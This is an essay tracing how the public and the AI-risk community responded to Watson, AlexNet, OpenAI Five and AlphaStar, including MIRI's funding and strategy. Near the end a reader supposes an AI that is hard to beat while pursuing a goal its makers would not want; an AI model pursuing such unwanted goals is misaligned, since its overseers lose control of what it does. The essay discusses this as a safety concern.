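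The New Atlantis blogger's more careful version of the criticism holds up better. The blogger sorted Watson's errors by kind. Watson gave "leg" as a gymnast's anatomical oddity, when the oddity was that he was missing one. It repeated a wrong answer that Jennings had just given, because it did not receive the other players' responses. It was weak on puns and on clues that required combining facts in sequence. A commenter fairly objected that finding a web page containing the answer is much easier than giving the answer, but the blogger could accept this and still maintain that Watson matched text without understanding it.

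Judging by Watson's method, I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine was little or no nearer. Two dozen researchers had spent four years building a system for one kind of question. The language models that later changed minds about AI came from a different line of work, in which a single neural network learns from enormous amounts of text. The sceptics were therefore roughly right about the method. Aaronson's remark about computing power has held up better than their confidence that nothing general followed from the match, since later progress depended heavily on more computation and data.

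### Medicine, jobs and a computing charity

The attention did produce responses, mostly in directions IBM had prepared. In June, Ferrucci was presenting health care, technical support and government as uses for the technology. To illustrate the growing hope that AI would improve medicine, Fast and Horvitz quote a 2013 article that describes Watson's next task as helping doctors make diagnoses at the Cleveland Clinic.

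According to Time's *10 Questions for IBM's Watson*, half of Watson's million-dollar prize went to World Community Grid, which uses volunteers' spare computer time for scientific research. IBM said the number of contributors rose by 700% in the week after the match, though that figure more plausibly describes new sign-ups than the total. Joining cost almost nothing, and the project could use everyone who signed up.

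People who worried about Watson were worried about jobs. In *Will IBM's Watson put your job in jeopardy?*, published on the second day of the broadcast, Ford (2011) agreed with the sceptics that Watson was a specialised program and that general AI was at least decades away. This did not reassure him, because most jobs are specialised too. Watson's specialisation made it look harmless to someone thinking about runaway machine intelligence but dangerous to someone thinking about call centres and legal research.

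Few people seem to have feared Watson itself. When a writer for the sociology site The Society Pages (2011) asked five students at a Watson event whether they were afraid of the machine, all five seemed puzzled by the question.

### What the Singularity Institute did with it

A worried donor who wanted to fund work on the problem would at first have found the Institute unready to use much more money. In the month of the broadcast, Karnofsky (2011), a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked the Institute's staff whether substantially more money would let them do substantially more, and they told him they had no immediate plans for it. The Institute was spending about $500,000 a year and had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky was writing two books on rationality, and the president, Michael Vassar, was planning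 an expert panel on subjects such as nutrition. A project to build a friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year, but the groundwork and the team for it did not yet exist.

The Institute's main donors had been persuaded without Watson. In May, Jaan Tallinn told GiveWell (2011) that the Institute was the first group to bring the problem to his attention. A LessWrong member who reviewed the Institute's tax returns in *SIAI* (2011) had expected many small donors but found that it relied heavily on a few large ones.

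By July the Institute was using Watson to raise money. Its *Announcing the $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011) cited the victory as a sign that AI was making steady progress, and quoted a journalist's call to move on from jokes about robot apocalypses to serious discussion. Supporters had promised to match gifts up to a total of $125,000. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's news posts from that year, donors gave the full amount, bringing the total with matching money to $250,000, more than a third of the year's contributions. An earlier drive with the same limit had also reached it, so the totals can't show whether Watson's win led people to give more.

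The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011), finished in August, does not mention Watson. The closest it comes is a remark that machines surpass human ability in new domains every year. It lists uses for another $500,000 a year: hiring two full-time researchers, running a summer programme for gifted young mathematicians and programmers, offering prizes for solving important problems, and hosting visiting professors and workshops. It also proposes lines of credit to cover recurring shortages of cash for payroll and event space.

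Even if viewers had paid for everything on that list on top of an ordinary year's growth, contributions would have reached only about $1.45 million, well below the $1.93 million at which a response would certainly have been visible.

The spillover the LessWrong commenter had hoped for came in October at the Singularity Summit, the Institute's annual conference, which usually drew about 1,000 people. *Towards a mind-stretching weekend in New York* (2011) reproduces the press release, which mentioned Watson's victory in its headline. Ferrucci and Jennings spoke at the conference, and Yudkowsky gave a talk on open problems in friendly AI.

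### Whether interest faded too soon

The economist Anthony Downs proposed in 1972 that public concern about a problem tends to pass through an "issue-attention cycle". At first only experts worry. Then a dramatic event brings alarm, along with confidence that the problem can be solved quickly. People gradually realise how much a solution would cost, interest declines, and another issue takes its place. Concern stays somewhat above its original level because organisations and programmes founded during the alarm carry on. On this model, anyone who wants to found one has to do it before the public loses interest.

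In Watson's case, the model suggests that the Institute was slow, since it had no plans for extra money in February and a list of uses for it only in August. By the time of AlphaGo's match in 2016, the next televised contest of this kind, more organisations were ready to use the attention.

But interest does not seem to have vanished. Watson still featured in a fundraising appeal five months after the match and headlined a conference after eight, and the share of *New York Times* articles about AI kept rising. A bigger difficulty for the explanation is that Downs's cycle starts with alarm about a problem, and the match caused very little alarm about the problem the Institute worked on. Viewers saw an impressive machine, made jokes about robot overlords (Jennings wrote one under his own last answer) and thought about doctors or jobs. If the Institute had responded faster, it could have reached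 more of them, but it would still have had to persuade them that there was a problem.

Its next fundraiser, over the winter, asked for $100,000 towards a new website, more research papers and a bigger Summit.

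## Recognition by those who could act: AlexNet in 2012

Watson reached millions of people but had little effect on most people who thought about AI risk. AlexNet, by contrast, received little public attention in autumn 2012, but computer-vision researchers changed their methods because of it, and companies paid large sums for people who could build more systems like it. The money and talent went into making AI more capable. The few people who worked on AI risk professionally kept to their existing plans.

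### How AlexNet won

The contest grew out of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li started at Princeton. Most of her colleagues worked with small datasets and doubted that a huge one would help. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, her team calculated that students would need more than 18 years to choose and label the pictures. Li instead hired workers through an online marketplace, and in about two years they finished a collection of 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories. It attracted little interest, so in 2010 she turned part of it into an annual competition with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training photographs. The winners in the first two years used established methods and barely improved on earlier work.

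In those methods, programmers decided what to look for in a picture. They wrote procedures that measured edges and textures at many points, and a statistical program then learned which measurements went with which label. AlexNet was a neural network, so it had no such procedures. A neural network consists of many simple units, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes the total on. Its builders start with random weights and run a labelled photograph through it. For each weight, they calculate whether raising or lowering it would have brought the output closer to the right label, and move it slightly in that direction. They repeat this with millions of photographs, and the network comes to detect edges, then shapes, then objects.

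The idea behind AlexNet was old. In 1998 the computer scientist Yann LeCun had described a network of seven layers and 60,000 weights that read documents. AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million weights. Li's photographs and the graphics processor, a chip designed to draw video games, made the larger size possible. An ordinary processor does its calculations mostly one after another, while a graphics processor does many small ones at once, which suits the arithmetic of training. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained AlexNet in five or six days on two of these chips, which were sold for gaming computers.

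*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* gives several reasons to see AlexNet's result as a change of method rather than just another record. AlexNet's winning error of 15.3% came from averaging the predictions of seven networks. A single network had an error of 18.2%, still eight points better than the runner-up, which also averaged several programs. On the 2010 contest's images, that year's winner had an error of 28.2%, the best result published since was 25.7%, and AlexNet's was 17.0%. AlexNet improved on the older methods by 8.7 points, after two years of work on them had gained 2.5.

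AlexNet's three creators also forecast that their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs [graphics processors] and bigger datasets". If they were right, future progress would need less human insight into each task than earlier progress had.

Krizhevsky presented AlexNet to a packed room at a conference in Florence in October. LeCun called it "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision". He had reason to be pleased, since AlexNet descended from his own design and a leading vision conference had recently rejected one of his papers because it used neural networks. Others in the room were impressed but unsure how far the result would carry. Recognising what a photograph shows is easier than locating each object in it, and nobody knew yet whether other laboratories could get such a finicky program to work. Both sceptics and believers went home to try it, and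 within a year or two most of the field had switched to neural networks.

### A front page without AlexNet

A month after the Florence conference, neural networks were on the front page of the *New York Times*. *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs* (Markoff, 2012) used the name "deep learning" for networks with many layers. The article did not mention AlexNet's win, but it described a drug-discovery contest that Hinton's students had won, a Swiss program that identified German traffic signs better than people, a Google network that taught itself from 14 million pictures, and a Microsoft demonstration that turned a lecture into spoken Mandarin.

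So the press missed the milestone but covered the broader development. Anyone interested in general AI could have read that one method was winning in vision, speech and chemistry, and that Hinton's team had won the chemistry contest with no specific knowledge of how the molecules behave. Hinton told Markoff that the approach "scales beautifully" and that one only had to "keep making it bigger and faster". In hindsight, this was the most important statement in the article for AI safety. The danger the article raised was that robots might replace workers, the same worry Watson had prompted.

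The traffic-sign program also shows that AlexNet was less sudden than its reputation suggests. In *2011* (2021), Schmidhuber counts four vision contests that a similar network from his own laboratory won between May 2011 and September 2012, also on graphics processors. He has an obvious interest in the credit, but Markoff's article confirms the traffic-sign result. *The Great A.I. Awakening* (The New York Times, 2016) traces the successes of Google's neural-network group back to 2011. AlexNet settled an argument that had been going on for some time, and some of those who acted on the result were already partly convinced.

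### Forty-four million dollars for three people

Hinton and his two students set up a company with no product so that a larger company could hire them by buying it. Google bought it within months for $44 million, according to Understanding AI. That was more than forty times what the Singularity Institute received in donations in 2012. Hinton split the next decade between Google and his university. Sutskever spent a few years at Google and then co-founded OpenAI.

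Facebook hired LeCun in December 2013 to run a new AI laboratory. In a prologue and epilogue to a 2017 reprint of their paper, AlexNet's creators listed Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu among the companies using such networks widely. They also reported that by 2015 error rates had fallen by another factor of three, bringing them close to human performance on still images.

These companies' researchers were in the room or heard about the result quickly, the companies had money, and their purchases left a public trace. They also had an easy judgement to make before buying. Google only had to decide that better image recognition would improve its products, whereas a donor to safety work had to judge whether a program that could tell a leopard from a jaguar brought general AI closer.

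The boom may also have made it harder to hire people for safety work, since a student who could train these networks in 2013 could choose among some of the richest employers in the world. But the safety institutes were looking for mathematicians, and there is little sign that they were competing for such students.

### The Institute's plans, before and after

The Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, grew in autumn 2012, but not because of AlexNet. MIRI's *September 2012 Newsletter* (2012) announced two new full-time researchers. Alex Altair was to make the theory of "Friendly AI", meaning AI that has humane values and keeps them as it improves itself, more mathematically rigorous. Kaj Sotala was writing papers on strategy. The newsletter is dated 21 September, and the contest results came out on 30 September, according to the software company Pinecone.

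The same newsletter reported that Sotala and the Oxford institute's Stuart Armstrong had studied 257 predictions about when AI would arrive. More than a third of the forecasters had expected it 16 to 25 years after making their prediction. People who had just spent months studying the poor record of such forecasts had some reason to be wary of excitement over a single result.

The Institute also had contact with people who understood the result. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, was on the programme of its annual conference on 13 and 14 October, two weeks after the results. The four participants in its first research workshop, in November, worked on a way for a logical system to assign probabilities to statements about its own beliefs.

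From January to March 2013 the Institute, by then renamed MIRI, reconsidered its whole strategy with advice from more than twenty outsiders. This was the obvious time for AlexNet to influence its plans. MIRI (2013) announced that it would do less public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI, and explained both changes at length. It argued that outreach had uncertain value and that Oxford and Cambridge could do it with more prestige. Good strategic research was hard to buy because few people could do it, but any capable mathematician could work on the mathematics without first accepting the Institute's views on AI. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had commented on a draft result within hours.

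None of these reasons concerns what AI systems could do. A typical problem on the new agenda was how a program that rewrites itself could trust its successor, given that a theorem in logic limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability. Better image recognition does not change that problem. MIRI's *2013 in Review* reports that the organization published about as much Friendly AI research that year as in all earlier years combined. So research output did increase after AlexNet, but the increase came from the change of plan, which had causes other than AlexNet.

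A year later, in MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), Muehlhauser wrote that events since April 2013 had made him more confident in the direction. He proposed cutting outreach further and putting more into the technical agenda.

### Opaque, or merely unfashionable

The reason the success of neural networks made so little impression on these people has been disputed ever since. The essayist gwern, in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, counts himself among those who got it wrong, and asks why he "and everyone else" ignored the approach for so long. He argues that the evidence was misleading. With small computers and little data, a method in which the programmer supplies the knowledge will beat one that learns everything from scratch, so the most general method looks the worst. Nobody then funds it, so nobody finds out how it behaves at scale until computing becomes cheap enough for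 a few graduate students to try. He thinks even a clever reader of the 1990s literature could not have avoided this mistake by argument alone.

Yudkowsky's defenders also say he never denied that neural networks could work. They say he objected that nobody could see inside them, which would make them very hard to trust with great power, and that he preferred systems mathematicians could analyse. On this view, he was wrong only about how soon the networks would succeed.

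Yudkowsky's critics think this is too generous. They cite a 2008 post in which he mocked people's hopes for neural networks, and a Facebook discussion from around 2015 in which, according to one participant, he said that deep learning was not the royal road to general AI. They argue that someone who really expected neural networks to work would have written differently. In their view, he shared a prejudice against neural networks with most of the AI field, and it shaped a whole research programme.

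The best evidence from the period is MIRI's (2014) transcript of a conversation on 27 October 2013, a year after AlexNet's results were presented in Florence. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser were defending their strategy to Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Amodei asked about something close to AlexNet. He wanted to know whether, if Google built a vision system in ten or twenty years that was about as good as the human visual cortex and used something like a neural network, Yudkowsky would be comfortable putting it inside a Friendly AI.

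Yudkowsky first asked whether the system worked the way the brain does. He thought it very plausible that most of the cortex does more or less the same thing, and if so, a vision system built on the same principle would probably generalise to other tasks. Amodei told him to assume it had not been copied from the brain, and they agreed to treat it as specialised vision. Yudkowsky was then "basically happy" to include it, but was not sure how much one could do with it.

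His question was the right one, because whether an image-recognition result bears on general AI depends on whether the method behind it works on other problems. Eleven months earlier, a newspaper's front page had carried some evidence that it did. Amodei's timescale also looks cautious, since networks came close to human performance on still images by 2015, although sorting photographs is only part of what the visual cortex does.

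The transcript supports the claim about opacity. Yudkowsky complained that with an opaque program one can say "it recognized the last 1000 cats, great" but can't look inside to find out why, so failures in new circumstances come without warning. He was nervous about opaque parts that chose actions or changed the system's own code, but relaxed about those that only supplied beliefs about the world, because reality corrects wrong beliefs.

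Muehlhauser told the meeting that the fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", so the charge of prejudice fits him badly. MIRI was working on something else because such a kluge would not be safe, just as engineers do not write autopilot software by the quickest method. Someone who already expected machine learning to reach general AI first would have learned little from AlexNet except that this might happen sooner.

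The two accounts depend on the word "sooner". If opacity was the only problem with neural networks, their sudden success was bad news, and one would expect a warning or an attempt to study their internals. Designing a safe alternative from the ground up makes sense only if there is plenty of time. In the meeting, Yudkowsky talked about AI projects "30 years from now" and expected commercial systems to stay well below human levels of abstraction, an expectation that language models have since overturned. The opacity defence is accurate about his objection, but it can't explain the lack of urgency unless he also believed success was far off, which is most of what the critics allege.

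Muehlhauser was less definite about timing and argued for uncertainty in MIRI's *When Will AI Be Created?*, written in May 2013 in response to a run of press articles. According to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, his reasons were that surveys of experts are unreliable, that faster hardware is not enough without software, and that software may advance in jumps. Someone who expects occasional jumps can see one without changing the forecast much. The essay remained a standard text on the question, and in 2014 *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* set it alongside the relevant pages of Bostrom's book.

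gwern's trap excuses the scepticism of 2008 much better than that of 2013. On his own telling, the trap ends once cheap hardware produces results nobody can deny, and AlexNet was such a result. Vision researchers had shared the prejudice and gave it up within two years. But they had a scoreboard, and anyone who kept to the old methods lost the next contest. Nothing comparable told MIRI's researchers whether their mathematics would apply to the systems that companies were going to build.

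### The Cambridge centre

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a new organisation at Cambridge that studies threats to human survival, was founded by the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn. It received wide press coverage in November 2012, within weeks of the Florence workshop where AlexNet's results were presented, and the timing makes it look like a response.

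AlexNet cannot have been the reason for founding the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, because Price and Tallinn were interested in AI risk before the contest. Tallinn was already one of the Singularity Institute's main donors. Price has written that his interest began when he shared a taxi with Tallinn in Copenhagen in the summer of 2011. In August 2012, weeks before the contest, the two published an article on whether people could keep a powerful AI under control.

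MIRI cited the centre's press coverage as a reason to do less outreach itself. The total amount of work can stay flat when one small organisation takes over another's.

### A long lag or no effect

AlexNet may have influenced safety work years later, through the systems that descended from it. DeepMind's Atari-playing program of 2013 combined a similar network with learning by trial and error, and later milestones built on the same approach. gwern describes such a delay in his own case. He followed the field from AlexNet onwards and "gradually" became convinced that deep learning offered a possible path to general AI, through years of reading papers and occasional jolts such as AlphaGo.

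MIRI was also slow to respond, announcing a second research agenda, on systems descended from current machine learning, in May 2016, three and a half years after the contest. That same year Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years but gave $500,000 instead. It judged that MIRI had made limited progress, and its technical advisers, including Amodei and Steinhardt, strongly agreed that the older agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within twenty years. If AlexNet affected safety funding in this way, one of its first effects was to reduce a grant to the field's oldest organisation.

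Gifts to MIRI more than doubled between 2012 and 2016, but the income figures can't establish whether there was a delayed response to AlexNet. Extending the earlier calculation to four years gives an ordinary range of changes in income from a fall of two fifths to a tenfold rise, so even a response that more than tripled MIRI's income could go undetected.

Better evidence would come from individuals. If AlexNet gradually persuaded the people who saw it, those closest to computer vision should have moved into safety work earliest and cited it in applications and letters written at the time. If later systems persuaded them, people of any speciality should have arrived in waves after those systems and cited them instead. Surveys would help only if someone had run them both before and after AlexNet. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom began polling experts for *Future Progress in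 Artificial Intelligence* in November 2012, but one round can't show whether opinions had just shifted. gwern's recollection favours gradual persuasion, but it was written years later and comes from one unusually attentive reader.

Even good testimony would not show what would have happened without AlexNet. Schmidhuber's laboratory was already winning contests with similar networks and Google already had a neural-network group, so another team would probably have produced the decisive result within a year or two. In that case, deep learning may have had an enormous delayed effect on AI safety even though the 2012 contest had very little. Two of AlexNet's three creators eventually turned to AI safety, after a decade of helping to build the systems that alarmed them. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and Sutskever founded a company called Safe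 Superintelligence in 2024.

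## Judging what a game victory shows: OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, 2018–2019

The small community of people who worried about AI risk said almost nothing about AlexNet's win but paid much closer attention to the game victories. When DeepMind released recordings of AlphaStar's games, members watched them, counted the program's commands, and argued for months over whether beating professionals at a video game is evidence about general AI.

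### How the programs learned

Both programs used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make actions that turned out better than expected more likely. OpenAI Five started with random weights and no examples of human play. OpenAI (2018) reported that June that the heroes (the characters that players control) wandered aimlessly around the map in the first games, but consistently used basic human strategies after several days of training.

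OpenAI Five read the state of the game seven or eight times a second as a list of about 16,000 numbers, such as positions and health. Five copies of one network each controlled a hero and chose among thousands of possible actions. A game lasts about 45 minutes, so with a reward only at the end, it would be hard to tell which of some 20,000 moves had helped. OpenAI therefore also rewarded gold, kills and destroyed buildings. It subtracted the other team's average reward so that the two sides could not both gain by cooperating.

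How far ahead the program looks depends on γ (gamma), a number slightly below 1. A reward n moves away counts γⁿ as much as an immediate one. With γ at 0.998, a reward loses half its value after about 350 moves, or 46 seconds of play. OpenAI raised γ to 0.9997 during training, which stretched the 46 seconds to about five minutes. An existing algorithm, run on far more computers, was enough for planning over such long periods, though many researchers, including OpenAI's own, had expected this to need a new kind of algorithm.

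OpenAI Five learned through self-play, or playing against copies of itself. The opponent was the current version in 80% of games and an older version in the rest, so that the program would not lose the ability to beat strategies it no longer used. By April 2019 it had played the equivalent of 45,000 years of *Dota 2* in ten months. OpenAI attributed the improvement since the defeats of August 2018 mainly to eight times as much training computation.

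Self-play alone worked badly for *StarCraft II*, a war game in which two players build up economies and armies. Its strategies beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a program that keeps adapting to its latest opponent can go round the circle without improving. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe DeepMind's solution. They first trained networks to copy human players, using 971,000 recorded games. The copies alone outranked 84% of players. Then they put the copies into a league with three kinds of member:

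- Main agents tried to beat everyone.
- Main exploiters played only against the main agents and looked for their weaknesses.
- League exploiters looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat.

Twelve networks trained side by side for 44 days, and the league saved almost 900 frozen copies of them as opponents. Main agents played more often against the copies they were least likely to beat. The chance of drawing an opponent was proportional to (1 − x)ᵖ, where x is the agent's probability of beating that opponent and p sets how strongly the draw favours hard opponents. With p at 2, an opponent the agent beat half the time came up 25 times as often as one it beat nine times in ten.

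### The match records

The public saw only part of the record. OpenAI tested OpenAI Five against several professional teams in private, and DeepMind kept AlphaStar's ten wins from December 2018 secret until a broadcast on 24 January 2019.

| Date | Program | Opponent | Won–lost | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | OpenAI Five | Commentators and former professionals | 2–1 | Audience picked the program's heroes in the third game |
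| 9 August 2018 | OpenAI Five | Team Secret (private) | 1–2 | |
| 22–23 August 2018 | OpenAI Five | paiN Gaming and a team of Chinese stars | 0–2 | Third party picked the heroes |
| October 2018 to February 2019 | OpenAI Five | Three professional teams (private) | 10–0 | |
| 13 April 2019 | OpenAI Five | OG, the world champions | 2–0 | 17 heroes available |
| 18–21 April 2019 | OpenAI Five | Anyone who signed up online | 7,215–42 | 17 heroes available |
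| December 2018 | AlphaStar | TLO and MaNa (private) | 10–0 | One race, whole map in view |
| 24 January 2019 | AlphaStar | MaNa (live) | 0–1 | Had to move a camera; seven days' training |
| Summer 2019 | AlphaStar | Anonymous opponents online | Rated above 99.8% of players | Had to move a camera; speed limit |

After August 2018, OpenAI Five won twelve games in a row against professionals. It also won 99.4% of its online games, but OpenAI counted a game as a win if the humans left early, which happened in 3,140 of the 7,215 wins. Without those games, the win rate falls only to 99.0%. Of the 3,193 teams it played online, 29 won at least once.

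AlphaStar's final rating is based on 30 games with each of the three races. About 90,000 people were active enough on the European server to have a ranking, and AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of them, which leaves roughly 180 above it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these anonymous games do not measure how easily someone could learn to exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

### Seventeen heroes

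*Dota 2* players normally choose from 117 heroes, each with its own abilities, but OpenAI Five could play only 17. Its opponents had to choose from the same 17. In June 2018, when the list was also short, OpenAI conceded that the restriction made the game very different from *Dota 2* at the highest level.

Restricting the hero pool removed most of the choice of teams. Seventeen heroes allow about 4.9 million different match-ups of five against five, while 117 allow more than 22 quadrillion. In August 2018, when the pool had 18 heroes and 11 million match-ups, OpenAI (2018) had the program estimate its chance of winning from every match-up and searched for the best picks. No one could do that for the full game. The picks also mattered a great deal. In the third game that month, the audience deliberately chose bad heroes for the program, which estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% before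 the start and lost.

OpenAI attributed the limit on heroes to training time. In its experiment, expanding the pool to 80 heroes slowed early training by only about a fifth. But when the team tried 25 heroes in earnest, the program reached about the 95th percentile of players with the new ones and did not improve fast enough to reach professional level by April. The second result is the better guide, because the experiment covered only early training, when the program was far from professional strength. OpenAI Five therefore beat the world champions at a reduced version of their game, in which the champions could not use much of what they knew about the other hundred heroes.

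### The fairness dispute

Players complained that AlphaStar won by speed. DeepMind's January announcement included a chart showing that AlphaStar issued 277 commands a minute on average, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and DeepMind concluded that the program had won through better decisions. Players objected that the averages were misleading. Professionals press many keys that do nothing, to keep their fingers warm or because a held key repeats, while nearly all of AlphaStar's commands had an effect. Five days later DeepMind added a note that TLO's figure came from rapid-fire keys and that AlphaStar's useful commands sometimes came in faster bursts than either player's.

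Korzekwa (2019) tried to settle the question in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, written for AI Impacts, a group that studies the pace of AI progress. He measured about ten of the busiest five-second stretches in each of AlphaStar's five wins over MaNa and each of 15 tournament games between professionals. He also noted whether the player was fighting during each stretch, since quick, exact commands matter most in battle.

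Professionals often reached 550 to 600 commands a minute outside battle, but usually only 200 to 350 during it. Korzekwa found no case in which a human clearly exceeded about 450 in battle with commands that all served the fight. In every win over MaNa, AlphaStar had at least one burst of nearly 500, and six times it stayed above 500 for more than five seconds with perfect accuracy. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar's speed had substantially influenced the result. He also thought that seeing the whole map at once had probably helped it, because it could fight in several places without using commands to look around.

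Korzekwa was cautious about his findings because he was not an expert player, he judged by eye what counted as battle, and his software sometimes misplaced commands by a few seconds. He had expected the comparison to be easy but found it hard, even though the recordings contained every command.

DeepMind met most of the objections in the October version, which was limited to 22 actions in five seconds. TLO, who had helped set the limits, thought the games felt fair. Vinyals and colleagues also tested different speed limits in a simplified version of the training. A tighter limit made the program weaker, but so did a looser one, possibly because the program then practised fast fighting instead of learning new strategies. By October, then, AlphaStar's strength did not come from speed alone, though the test doesn't show how it would have done against MaNa in December at human speed.

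The dispute mattered to people worried about AI risk because machines were already known to be fast, and the interesting question, as Korzekwa put it, was whether AI could make better decisions than people. One participant in an online discussion of the January matches objected that this view was too comforting, since a machine with poor strategy and perfect execution could still be dangerous. Another saw the misleading chart as a bad sign for AI governance, because it suggested that a leading laboratory would present its results to its own advantage.

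### Whether AlphaStar could reason

The fullest case against reading much into AlphaStar was an essay published in November 2019, days after the Grandmaster result. The writer, who followed AI risk and had watched a lot of professional *StarCraft II*, praised DeepMind for getting reinforcement learning to work at all in such a large game, since the program had to learn concepts such as "attack this unit" and not just where to click. But the writer argued that AlphaStar executed a few solid plans extremely well and barely reacted to its opponent's actions.

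The proposed explanation was that AlphaStar lacked causal reasoning of the form "if I did this, they could do that, so I had better do something else". Its training could replace a losing plan with a better one over millions of games, but on this view the program never worked out during a game why a plan would lose. The best evidence was how it placed its buildings, since each one matters little but the whole layout decides how a defence goes. In one game AlphaStar walled in its own troops with factories. It could have lifted the factories off and moved them, but it destroyed one and immediately began to rebuild it in the same place. A reader pointed out that AlphaStar had similarly learned to raise a barrier when attacked, but left gaps and sometimes raised it after the enemy had already run through.

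The author thought known methods could copy the behaviour of an agent that reasons causally, but only with enormous resources. The author considered causal reasoning the biggest known obstacle to general AI and thought AlphaStar had not brought a solution any closer.

Paul Christiano, who did safety research at OpenAI, disagreed in the comments. He considered causal reasoning just another kind of computation, which a search through possible network weights could eventually find. He pointed to the network in DeepMind's Go program, which played at professional level without looking ahead, even in positions that had not appeared in its training. He thought the large questions were how big a network would have to be to compete with a human, and whether it could learn by copying people instead of by expensive trial and error. His best guess was between a trillion and a quadrillion weights. The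 low end of that range was about 18,000 times the 55 million weights AlphaStar used when it played.

The author answered that the Go network had learned from a search that looked many moves ahead, which is impossible in a game as large as *StarCraft II*. Christiano thought the search made training perhaps ten times faster but did not change what a network could learn. One reader thought that handling so many possible situations was itself progress towards general AI, because the real world has even more of them. Another thought AlphaStar showed that AI might be only one idea away from handling the real world. A commenter on the January matches had said that a game which seemed to demand planning might not need it, and asked which other tasks would turn out the same way.

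Some of the evidence was weaker than it looked. Someone traced the factory game to a version of AlphaStar from midway through training. At an event soon afterwards, a newer version beat Serral, the 2018 world champion, in four games out of five, and the essay's author withdrew a suggestion that DeepMind had given up on beating the best players. But the author stood by the main criticism. Another strong player at the same event beat the program in seven games out of ten.

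Christiano's side of the argument has held up better. Language models learned first by imitating large amounts of human text and later also by reinforcement learning, and they now reason through long chains of hypotheticals. The essay could still be right about AlphaStar, since a small network trained on one game may well have lacked an ability that much larger ones acquired.

### Three reasons not to be alarmed

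Many people in this community stayed calm mainly because the victories were in games. A game has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play it millions of times. The AI researcher François Chollet had argued before these matches that nobody would learn anything from the outcome. If the program won, its makers had trained it on enough games, and if it lost, they would train it on ten times more. A reader who quoted him in January 2019 saw AlphaStar's league as a clever way to produce practice games, useful only where practice is easy to generate. OpenAI partly agreed, writing in April 2019 that its methods needed amounts of experience that could be impractical outside a game or simulation, though it had used the same training system to teach a robot hand to turn a block.

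OpenAI concluded that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale", while those who raise the domain objection cite scale as a reason to dismiss the result. Someone who took OpenAI's conclusion seriously in 2019 would have asked what other problems more computation might solve.

Repetition could also make a result less alarming. AlphaGo had already won in 2016, and few people change their minds over a milestone they expected. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance of general AI within twenty years, and that a program has a 60% chance of beating *StarCraft II* professionals by 2019 if general AI is that close and a 50% chance if it isn't. The win would move the odds from 1:4 to 1.2:4, raising the estimate only to 23%.

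Korzekwa's informal survey fits this explanation. He asked friends, colleagues and members of an effective altruism group on Facebook, who are about as close to a sample of potential safety donors as anyone collected. Of the 16 people who had an expectation, eight had expected a program as good as AlphaStar at around that time, one sooner and seven later. On average, AlphaStar arrived less than a year earlier than they had expected. Rohin Shah, who wrote weekly summaries of new alignment research, said OpenAI Five had been much better than he expected, and that AlphaStar would have been too if he hadn't already seen OpenAI Five. He also thought the dispute over superhuman speed hardly diminished the achievement.

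But if OpenAI Five surprised people who followed the field, repetition cannot explain why it drew so little response. The third possible explanation, that the matches exposed weaknesses, fits its two defeats at the game's main tournament in August 2018 well. Engadget's *AI isn't good enough to beat the best 'Dota 2' players* (2018) concluded that humans were still on top, at least for the moment. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* reported that both winning teams amused themselves by trapping the program's heroes in situations they could not escape. Newcomb's *Have Hope, Humanity* (2019), in Fortune, treated AlphaStar's debut similarly, with a headline about the single human win in eleven games. Like Watson's, these matches produced jokes about robot overlords.

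Players also found weaknesses in AlphaStar during the summer's anonymous games. Korzekwa collected reports that it blocked itself into its own base, crowded its troops into dangerous bottlenecks and kept using tactics that were failing. MaNa could still spot weaknesses in the October version. Even so, Korzekwa's *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) placed AlphaStar at roughly a high professional level.

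Weaknesses do not explain the reaction to the April 2019 match, though. OpenAI Five beat the world champions twice in public, and nearly all of the thousands of players who then tried to beat it failed. If visible mistakes were the main reason for the muted response, this result should have drawn a stronger response than AlphaStar did.

The domain objection applies to all of these results, and people stated it outright at the time. But the evidence that people held it comes from those who wrote about the results. Others who saw a headline and gave it no more thought may have had different reasons, or none.

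### The safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind

The companies themselves connected the games with safety. In *OpenAI Five intro*, Brockman introduced the August 2018 match by telling the audience that OpenAI's mission included making future systems safe and aligned with human values, and he called *Dota 2* a great training ground for AI. After the defeats that month, OpenAI described the game as a "safe sandbox" and, in a sentence at the end of an announcement, invited people who wanted to make advanced systems safe to apply for jobs. Christiano is also listed as a contributor to the June 2018 announcement, so the safety and game teams were in contact.

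DeepMind suggested that AlphaStar's training could help safety research because its league tended to find strategies that are hard to exploit. One reader objected that in the league "going wrong" only means losing the game. A program can be very hard to beat and still pursue a goal its makers would not want, and league training does not address that.

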